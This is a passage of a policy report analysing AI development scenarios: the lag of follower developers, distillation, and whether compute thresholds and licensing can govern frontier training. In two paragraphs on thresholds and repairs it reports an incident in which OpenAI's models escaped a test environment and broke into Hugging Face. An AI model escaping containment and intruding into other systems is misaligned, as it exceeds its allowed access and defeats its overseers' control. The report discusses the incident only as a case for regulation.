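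C1 with A3 is strained because it requires at least one of these arrangements to last. That condition is easier to meet than it first appears, because the grid includes developers who are almost a year behind. If matching Grok 4 six months later takes a quarter of its compute, at a cost of about $275 million, matching it after nearly 12 months costs about $70 million. The research leading up to the run would add to both figures.

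### What following has cost in practice

The estimates in the first section, which came from general trends, put a follower's compute at 13% to 25% of the leader's after six months. That would make today's world C1. Epoch AI's comparison lets us look at individual pairs of models.

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Three months later, DeepSeek released a version of R1 that had practically the same score and was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 12% as much. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed in August 2025, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score with 9% of its compute. Kimi K2.5 also slightly outscored Grok 4, released in July 2025, with little more than 1% of Grok 4's compute.

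The comparison with Grok 4 is the weakest of the three, because Epoch AI believes that xAI's model was inefficient for its size. A follower that needs 1% of an inefficient leader's compute might need a much larger share of an efficient leader's. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi K2.5 did not quite match GPT-5. The 9% and 12% figures fall on either side of the grid's one-tenth line, so nobody can say with confidence whether the present belongs to C1 or C2. The verdicts on both rows have to allow for the fact that about ten frontier developers already exist.

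Both rows are clearly compatible with a few developers. Even if following costs only a tenth as much as leading, following a developer with a $200 billion cluster would take $20 billion, which few organisations could raise. If the leading developer's budget is smaller, the low cost of following naturally leads to many developers.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag of the best open-weight model, which Raschka puts at about three months, changes from day to day. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag at release shows no steady trend across earlier models. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

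The lag is longer on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

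Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The analysis predates the newest models, but it gives a reason to trust the longer lags more than the three-month figure.

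The choice of test can also mislead people who compare forecasts with outcomes. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. The estimate and the benchmarks cover different abilities, and later measurements of cyber capabilities fall mostly at the lower end of Amodei's range.

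All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If the leader finishes a system months before releasing it, the public lag leaves that time out:

true lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Suppose a leader finishes a system in January and releases it in May, and a follower matches it in August and releases immediately. The public lag is three months, but the true lag is seven. Followers usually have more to gain from releasing quickly. Moonshot, for example, put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale 12 days before it published the weights. Epoch AI's comparison marks Google DeepMind's AI "co-mathematician" as unreleased and gives it no overall score, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead it is.

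A hidden lead could therefore push the followers past the grid's 12-month line. If the visible gap is three months, Raschka's figure, the leader would have to hold its models back about nine months longer than the follower does. If the gap is eight to ten months, as on private benchmarks, an extra two to four months would be enough.

That would still not make one company a durable leader, because a leader has to be ahead of every other developer, including those with closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the October scores on one index: 58 for Anthropic's best model, 55 for Moonshot's and 53 each for OpenAI's and Google's. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months. A lead of over a year has therefore occurred, but it was held by American models as a group over Chinese ones.

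### Does cheap copying end a monopoly?

The argument against combining C2 with A1 is that a rival can soon match each of the leader's systems. Six months after the leader finishes a new system, a rival can match it with less than a tenth of the training compute. At least one organisation somewhere in the world has that much compute and wants a frontier system, so it starts a training run, which takes about three months. A second developer therefore has an equal system nine months after the leader finished. The same thing happens to each later system, so the leader never stays 12 months ahead for three years.

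The best reply is the performance effect, which means that more efficient training helps the leader too. Pilz, Heim and Brown add that large investors have raised their spending faster than small ones. The leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely.

This is a good argument for a permanent gap in capability, but the grid measures the gap in months. If a follower matches every system nine months late, the leader always stays ahead, but never by 12 months. A nine-month lead may still be very valuable. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that in trading or litigation, where one side gains what the other loses, a slight advantage can bring most of the reward. But a scenario writer who means this kind of dominance should choose A2 or A3 and describe the leader's market power separately. If performance reaches a ceiling, the leader loses even the gap in capability.

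To keep a 12-month lead, the leader has to make one of the argument's premises false. It could start by withholding its best models or selling them only to selected customers, which would leave rivals with no outputs to train on. Whether this would help depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation.

Sources disagree about how much distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale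 distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The technical evidence fits the second view better. Epoch AI reviewed several cases and tentatively concluded that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. Small copies lose much of the original model's ability. On a mathematics competition test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. Learning to reason in varied settings also seems to require a model's own trial and error, so followers have to run that training themselves.

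The commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) notes that Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved even though Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. It takes this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. The example does contradict that claim, but it does not show how much copying contributes. According to Franzen, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, so much of its ability may date from before the new defences. Moonshot may also have found ways around them or used outputs it already had. The company attributes K3's gains to original changes in the model's architecture.

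Keeping methods secret is another defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. But secrets in AI have not lasted long. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less compute. Methods spread when people change jobs, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it.

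The leader might also use its best models to speed up its own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from this to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Faster research alone does not lengthen the leader's lead, measured in months, since a follower that copies each system nine months late is still nine months behind. The lead grows only if the leader makes discoveries faster than others can reproduce them.

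In that case the usual measure of lag could be misleading. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two measures. The first is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the second is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader makes a normal year's progress in three months. A follower that was level with it at the start is now three months behind by the first measure, but may need a year to catch up. The grid uses the first measure, so it would still count that follower as a frontier developer.

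Habit, integration with other products and economies of scale protect a leading developer's sales even when a rival's model is equally good, but they do not give the leader a better model. Feedback from users might, because the leader can train on it continuously. Interconnects calls continuous training on feedback the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate open-weight models.

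Withheld models, secret methods, automated research and private user data, when they work, make it expensive or impossible to match the leader within six months. Following is then no longer cheap, so the scenario has moved from C2 to C1, where the cost of compute is compatible with one durable leader. A writer who combines C2 with A1 and gives secrecy as the explanation has therefore described C1 with A1.

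C2 could be consistent with A1 if some obstacle prevented every rival from making or using a copy, even though training one took little compute. The leader might control so much of the world's chip supply that nobody else has even a tenth of its training compute. A law might allow only one company to train frontier systems, or the leader might buy every company that came close.

The compute needed to run a model is a subtler obstacle, because the grid's compute variable doesn't include it. A rival that cheaply trained an equally good model might still have a weaker system in use because it had too few chips to run it on. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect that having more compute to run models will help large investors defend against attacks, even when their models are no longer better.

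None of these obstacles exists on the necessary scale today. Several American companies have very large amounts of compute, and no state can stop developers everywhere else. But each obstacle is possible, and the grid describes what could happen over many years. C2 with A1 is therefore strained, and a scenario that uses it must include such an obstacle and an explanation of how it lasts for three years.

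### When leading is cheap

If an ordinary mid-sized company can afford to train a frontier system, many companies can, so C3 fits naturally with many developers. C3 can also fit with only a few developers, but then something other than training compute must keep the rest out.

The cost of research before the final training run may well limit the number of developers, even if the run itself is affordable. If final runs still used only a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a company that could afford a $10 million run might be unable to spend another $90 million on the research leading up to it. Skilled people are expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

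Companies may also see no reason to enter. If a good open-weight model is available for free, most businesses will download it instead of training their own, just as most do not write their own operating systems. There might then be only five frontier developers even if a thousand companies could afford to become one. C3 with A2 is strained because the scenario has to state which of these barriers applies.

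One durable leader is much harder to explain, because most of the obstacles that could support it under C2 disappear under C3. A shortage of chips cannot stop rivals, because C3 assumes that mid-sized companies can afford enough of them to train a frontier system. The leader cannot buy every company that might become a competitor. A ban would have to reach every capable company in every country. An advantage in running compute would have to hold against both mid-sized companies and the world's largest technology companies, which already own enormous numbers of chips.

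The remaining possibility is a secret method, which would have to stay secret for years while thousands of organisations had the means to try to rediscover it. The known cases are evidence against this. Outsiders came close to matching AlphaFold 2 in seven months and produced their own reasoning models in less than a year. C3 with A1 is therefore excluded, though on empirical rather than logical grounds and from a short record. If a developer's decisive method remained uncopied for more than a year although others could easily afford the compute to use it, the analyst should change the verdict to strained.

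## Does compute licensing still work when less compute is needed?

A state can control AI training through compute as long as training a frontier system takes tens of thousands of chips, because few people could hide that many. It loses this control once a few hundred chips are enough. How soon that happens depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Recent estimates of that rate are several times higher than the one analysts commonly used when the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024.

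### How control through compute works

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs, data and algorithms. Large amounts of compute are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas anyone who learns an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and hours. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

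A licensing system could use all four properties:

1. Chip makers record who buys their chips, and the state can block a sale.
2. Data centre operators register how many chips they have at each site.
3. Operators report any customer who uses enough chips for long enough to cross the threshold.
4. Developers estimate the total FLOP of a planned run and apply for a licence before they start.
5. The regulator compares the applications with the operators' reports and penalises anyone who trained without a licence.

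Suppose an operator reports that a customer used 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second, as assumed earlier, the chips can perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations in that time. The regulator then knows, without seeing any code, that the customer did not train a 10^26 FLOP model there. The regulator will find it harder to tell whether the customer trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. At 25% utilisation the chips performed about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, but half of those may have gone into answering users' questions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* describes the same problem for international agreements. Satellite images reveal large data centres, but outsiders cannot see what the chips inside are doing.

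The next table converts training compute into things a regulator might notice. It uses the earlier assumptions of 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, plus a new one of roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips for three months | Electricity | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 256,000 | 360 megawatts | $1.1 billion |
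| 10^26 | 51,000 | 71 megawatts | $220 million |
| 10^25 | 5,100 | 7 megawatts | $22 million |
| 10^24 | 510 | 0.7 megawatts | $2.2 million |
| 10^23 | 51 | 0.07 megawatts | $220,000 |

An electricity company will know about a new customer who needs 71 megawatts, but one who needs 0.7 megawatts could be running a large office building.

### A first filter or the whole rule

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as a first filter and as one regulatory tool among several. Training compute tends to rise with capability, and developers can calculate it before training begins. A regulator can therefore pick out a few models for closer study and leave the rest alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly uses compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and capability tests to decide which extra safety measures each model needs.

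Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

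Hooker's objection is more serious for the grid's licensing and international limit than for disclosure. If a threshold used as a first filter misses a dangerous model, the regulator may still learn of it from an incident report or a capability test. Under a licensing rule, a developer below the threshold never has to apply, so the regulator has no later chance to catch the model. Capability tests cannot easily replace the licensing threshold, because developers apply before training, when there is no finished model to test.

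### How a threshold erodes

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and better methods divide that amount by g every year. After t years it takes C₀ ÷ g^t. Let F be the smallest training run that a regulator can detect. The requirement reaches F when g^t = C₀ ÷ F, so the time until then is

T = ln(C₀ ÷ F) ÷ ln(g)

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP and a regulator can detect runs down to F = 10^24 FLOP, T is 4.2 years when g is 3 and 2 years when g is 10. This value of F is an illustrative assumption, equivalent to detecting about 510 chips running for three months.

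| Yearly fall in compute (g) | Basis | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | LessWrong analysis, median for 2023–2025 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | LessWrong analysis, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The threefold estimate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 work, and CFG still used it in 2025 as background for its scenarios. The newer estimates better describe how developers catch up, but they are very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval runs from 2 to 50, so T could be anywhere from 6.6 years down to 14 months. A scenario writer who needs licensing to last for a decade would have to assume a rate below all of these estimates, or a regulator who can detect much smaller training runs.

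The detection limit F also rises. Regulators notice buildings, chips and electricity, and each new generation of chips needs less of all three to do the same number of calculations. If F rises by a factor of h each year, the denominator becomes ln(g) + ln(h). With g at 10 and h at 1.4, T falls from 2 years to about 21 months.

The formula describes a fixed capability, such as finding serious software vulnerabilities as well as today's best model, and not the frontier, where developers have usually put the compute they saved into larger training runs. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP could therefore keep covering the newest systems while training runs well below it produce the capability that first worried lawmakers.

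People sometimes wrongly estimate g from the price of using models through developers' online services. CFG reports that this price has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the capability. Putting those numbers into the formula would give anything from 2.1 years to 8 months. But the price of use depends on the size of the finished model, the chips that run it and the seller's profit margin. It can even fall while training compute rises, because a developer may train a small model for longer than usual to make it cheaper to run.

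### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a well-known threshold, according to an article in the Chinese technology press (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These included some models that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute than the threshold. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI's growing role in algorithm research to speed it up further.

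Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two statements may both be true, since "most" Claude models need not include the largest. But compute can be counted, so a tenfold disagreement shows how little information about it is public. Developers usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's had a downside.

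backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so any pause under Plan A would have to be shorter.

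Commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities take. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since have reduced the requirement about threefold. If both guesses are right, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, or about 51,000 chips for three months. A regulator could probably also find a run between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because it still takes thousands of chips, but the 10^26 threshold that lawmakers chose is too high to cover it.

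People may also blame a badly placed threshold for other gaps in a law. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation. But according to KQED, California's law did not require a report because developers must report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and because the law exempts the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Lowering the threshold would not have changed either rule.

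### What a training threshold leaves out

A developer can improve a model after training by giving it more compute to work on each task. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make a model trained below a compute threshold as powerful as one trained above it. Still, someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it, because getting past each plateau in performance takes substantial research. But Ord also reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute.

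Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model, so two customers with the same model could be on opposite sides of the threshold. However, heavy inference also takes chips, so a state that monitors clusters may notice a company using tens of thousands of chips to run a modest model. A rule that covers only training would still give the state no power to intervene.

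Compute licensing can also miss developers who reuse existing models. Distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, as the previous section explained. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Someone who downloads an open-weight model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could therefore alter it with less than 10^24 FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines how developers can use such differences to avoid falling under a rule as written. California's law closes part of this gap by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original run.

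Developers can also distribute one training run over several data centres. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites periodically combine their changes. Slow connections waste some of the compute, so distributing a run does not lower its total FLOP. A licensing rule based on that total still applies, but the run is harder for a regulator to detect because no single site looks large enough for it.

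Even a training run at a single site can fall outside a rule based on cluster size. Juijn, a researcher at the Centre for Future Generations, proposed that the EU and the United States monitor clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP per second, as well as training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The cluster limit is equivalent to about 100,000 of the chips assumed here. A cluster half that size, at 25% utilisation, can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. The limit on training runs covers this case in principle, but the authorities might not know about the run unless the developer told them.

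### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If it is right about this, it is hard to argue that the recommendation is meant to burden rivals.

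A tenfold cut in the threshold gains ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. That is 2.1 years at the old threefold rate, one year at tenfold and about ten months at 16-fold. Further cuts stop helping once the threshold reaches the smallest run that the regulator can detect, because the regulator couldn't enforce a lower one.

Each time the threshold is lowered, the rule also covers more developers. The median forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* put about twice as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Sacks objected that a 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller companies and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage. A run of that size costs about $22 million on the assumptions above, so the rule would not yet affect a typical start-up, but the objection becomes stronger as the threshold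 falls further.

Regulators could instead adjust the compute measure for better methods. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which multiplies the actual FLOP by the gain in efficiency since a chosen date. If efficiency improves 16-fold in the year after that date, a run of 10^25 FLOP at the end of the year counts as 1.6 × 10^26. The threshold would no longer weaken as methods improve, but the regulator would have to know how efficient each developer's methods were, and developers guard that information closely.

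OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so a developer cannot use them to pass such a limit unnoticed. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026). A laboratory could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

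Tracking chips would help in a different way, by reducing F. Manufacturers could report every sale, or build chips that report where they are and how many other chips they work with. The state might then notice groups of a few hundred chips. But chips already in use would lack built-in tracking and would stay outside the system for years unless their owners registered them.

Rules on deployment avoid the need to measure training. A state could require permission to sell any model above a certain capability, however little compute it took to train. But some harm may occur before any sale. According to KQED, OpenAI said that one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a pre-release model, which a rule on sales would not have covered.

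Rules could also apply to companies instead of models. A large developer would then remain covered even if all its new models fell below the threshold. California's law partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A purely company-based rule would suit a world in which large firms lead and few others can follow, but it would leave out the small developers who become important when compute is cheap.

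### Thresholds in law and proposals, December 2026

The rules and proposals that specify an amount of compute call for information, evaluation or safety measures. None of those below requires developers to get permission before training a model.

| Rule or proposal | Compute threshold | Status | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction |
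| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | Disclosure, incident reports |
| Anthropic's recommendation for US law | 10^25 FLOP | Proposed | Safety rules for large developers |
| Juijn's EU–US monitoring | 10^26 FLOP per run, 10^20 FLOP per second per cluster | Proposed | Monitoring and information-sharing |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a potential "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it and manage its risks. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections, fine developers and have a model taken off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). These powers are strong, but the Office uses them after a model has been trained. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The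 Office also depends on what developers disclose. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post.

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament keeps up to date. The amendments postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI and add bans on some kinds of sexual content.

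California's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026. Large developers must disclose how they manage risk and report critical safety incidents, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply. AEI's report on this law and its counterparts in New York and Illinois argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Compute thresholds quickly become outdated, which supports that argument, but this also weakens any disclosure law that relies on a fixed threshold.

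California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from November for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and development, and power to order a dangerous model shut down. The state would also gain authority to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. This cap would restrict development directly, but it would limit a kind of research rather than an amount of compute, so it would need its own value in the grid.

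President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several bills would now create federal rules. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not enforce their own laws on AI development for three years. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

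International plans are less advanced. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, but the US government opposes international regulation. Monitoring alone doesn't set a cap, but it could be a first step towards the grid's international limit.

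### Judging the nine pairs

The grid's definitions need two clarifications before anyone can judge the pairs. First, the earlier definition lets a rule count as effective even if its threshold is too high to cover anyone. An effective licence must therefore cover the training of frontier systems, including systems from developers almost 12 months behind the leader. An effective international cap must keep limiting what the best systems can do. Second, a very strict cap would make frontier training cheap by banning expensive training runs, so the three compute values describe what training would cost without the rule.

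| | R1: disclosure only | R2: effective national licensing | R3: effective international limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1: costly to lead and to follow** | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| **C2: costly to lead, cheap to follow** | Compatible | Strained: the state must detect and license runs about a hundredth the size of the leader's | Strained: states must also slow the spread or improvement of training methods |
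| **C3: cheap to lead** | Compatible | Excluded | Excluded |

Lawmakers could still require developers to disclose their safety plans if training needed very little compute, but they would need a criterion other than FLOP to define which developers are covered.

Licensing is compatible with C1 because even the followers need a lot of hardware. If the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, a developer almost 12 months behind a leader at Grok 4's scale needs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16,000 chips for three months. An international cap is also compatible with C1. It would need frequent revision at that rate, but C1 includes worlds where methods improve slowly and a cap could last for years.

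C2 means that matching the leader takes less than a tenth of its compute after six months and, at the same pace, less than a hundredth after a year. Matching a leader at Grok 4's scale after a year would therefore take at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,500 chips for three months. A state could plausibly detect that with good reports from data centres, but to require a licence for it, the state would have to set its threshold at about a hundredth of the leader's compute. None of the thresholds in the table above is that low for a leader of this size.

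An international limit is harder to maintain under C2. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would take 10^24 or less a year later, so states that kept lowering their cap to match would soon reach the smallest training runs they could detect. To make the limit last, they would also have to restrict research on training methods or keep the results secret. Plan A's policy of publishing algorithmic advances would work against this.

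Under C3, the followers' training runs become too small to find. Suppose a frontier run costs $10 million, which pays for about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 16-fold rate, a developer almost a year behind, who still counts as being at the frontier, can match the system with about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That run takes about 140 chips three months and costs around $600,000. A data centre with a million chips has room for about 7,000 such runs at once, and many ordinary companies could do one on their own hardware.

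Established developers would probably obey a licensing rule even if nobody checked, since they have reputations and assets to lose. But a rule that depends on everyone with $600,000 choosing to comply is too fragile to count as effective over several years. The regulator could examine capable models when they come onto the market, but it couldn't independently establish how much compute their developers had used, and it would never see models that were kept private.

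An international limit has the same weakness in every country, and a single uncooperative state could shelter many developers. Both exclusions are empirical and depend on the tools available in December 2026 and on how fast methods improve. If methods improved only threefold a year, the follower in the example would need about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the assumed detection limit. In that case, or if states learned to track chips in groups of about a hundred, the analyst should change the verdicts from "excluded" to "strained".

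## Can many developers coexist with effective licensing?

Many developers can coexist with effective licensing if licensing still works after an occasional breach and if developers need something, such as chips or customers, that they cannot get without a licence. If a single breach would defeat the purpose of licensing, the two probably cannot coexist for long. It is therefore debatable whether a scenario that includes both is contradictory.

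| | R1: disclosure only | R2: effective national licensing | R3: effective international limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1: one durable leader** | Compatible | Compatible | Strained: the leader must stay ahead without larger training runs, and other states must accept its lead |
| **A2: a few** | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| **A3: many** | Compatible | Disputed: excluded if a single breach defeats the rule, strained if breaches only have to be a small share | Excluded: a single breach defeats a cap |

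Disclosure rules are compatible with any number of developers because they do not require anyone to stop training. A government that wants more than disclosure can also bargain directly with a few companies. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Amazon did not sign, although its model Ergo makes it a frontier developer under the grid's definition.

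National licensing is compatible with one durable leader, even a very powerful one. The Centre for Future Generations notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions when negotiating with governments. A leader with that much influence might get every licence it wanted, but it would not be breaching the rule, so the licensing would still count as effective in the grid's sense.

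### Why many developers might defeat licensing

Licensing makes it more expensive to become a developer. Applicants must pay for lawyers, security and tests, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it adds 0.5% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion, but 25% to those of one that spends $20 million. Established developers may also shape the rules in their own favour, a problem known as regulatory capture, which need not involve corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because of this danger.

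Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies. The FRONTIER Act, as originally introduced in the US Congress, would vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is harder with licensing as the grid defines it, because it has to cover followers almost 12 months behind the leader, however small they are.

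Higher costs would reduce the number of developers, but more than ten might still be willing to pay. Evasion is a more direct reason to exclude the pair, because each additional developer is another one that might train without a licence. Suppose each developer does so with probability p in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that n developers all comply for t years is then

(1 − p)^(n × t)

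The next table uses p = 2%, which is only an illustration.

| Developers | Chance of no breach in one year | Chance of no breach in three years | Expected breaches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 82% | 55% | 0.2 |
| 11 | 80% | 51% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 36% | 5% | 1 |

With five developers, the regulator should expect one breach every ten years, and with fifty, one every year, though in both cases 98% of developers comply in a given year. Whether the rule counts as ineffective depends on whether "rarely" in the grid's definition refers to the number of breaches or the share of developers who commit them. The number matters most if one unlicensed system could cause a catastrophe, while the share matters more if the purpose is to make most developers test and secure their systems.

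Even on the strict reading, the odds barely change at the boundary between "a few" developers and "many". Ten developers have a 55% chance of going three years without a breach, and eleven have a 51% chance. Fifty developers would be much less likely to avoid one, but A3 also includes eleven, and one workable case is enough to keep a pair.

### Independence and inspection capacity

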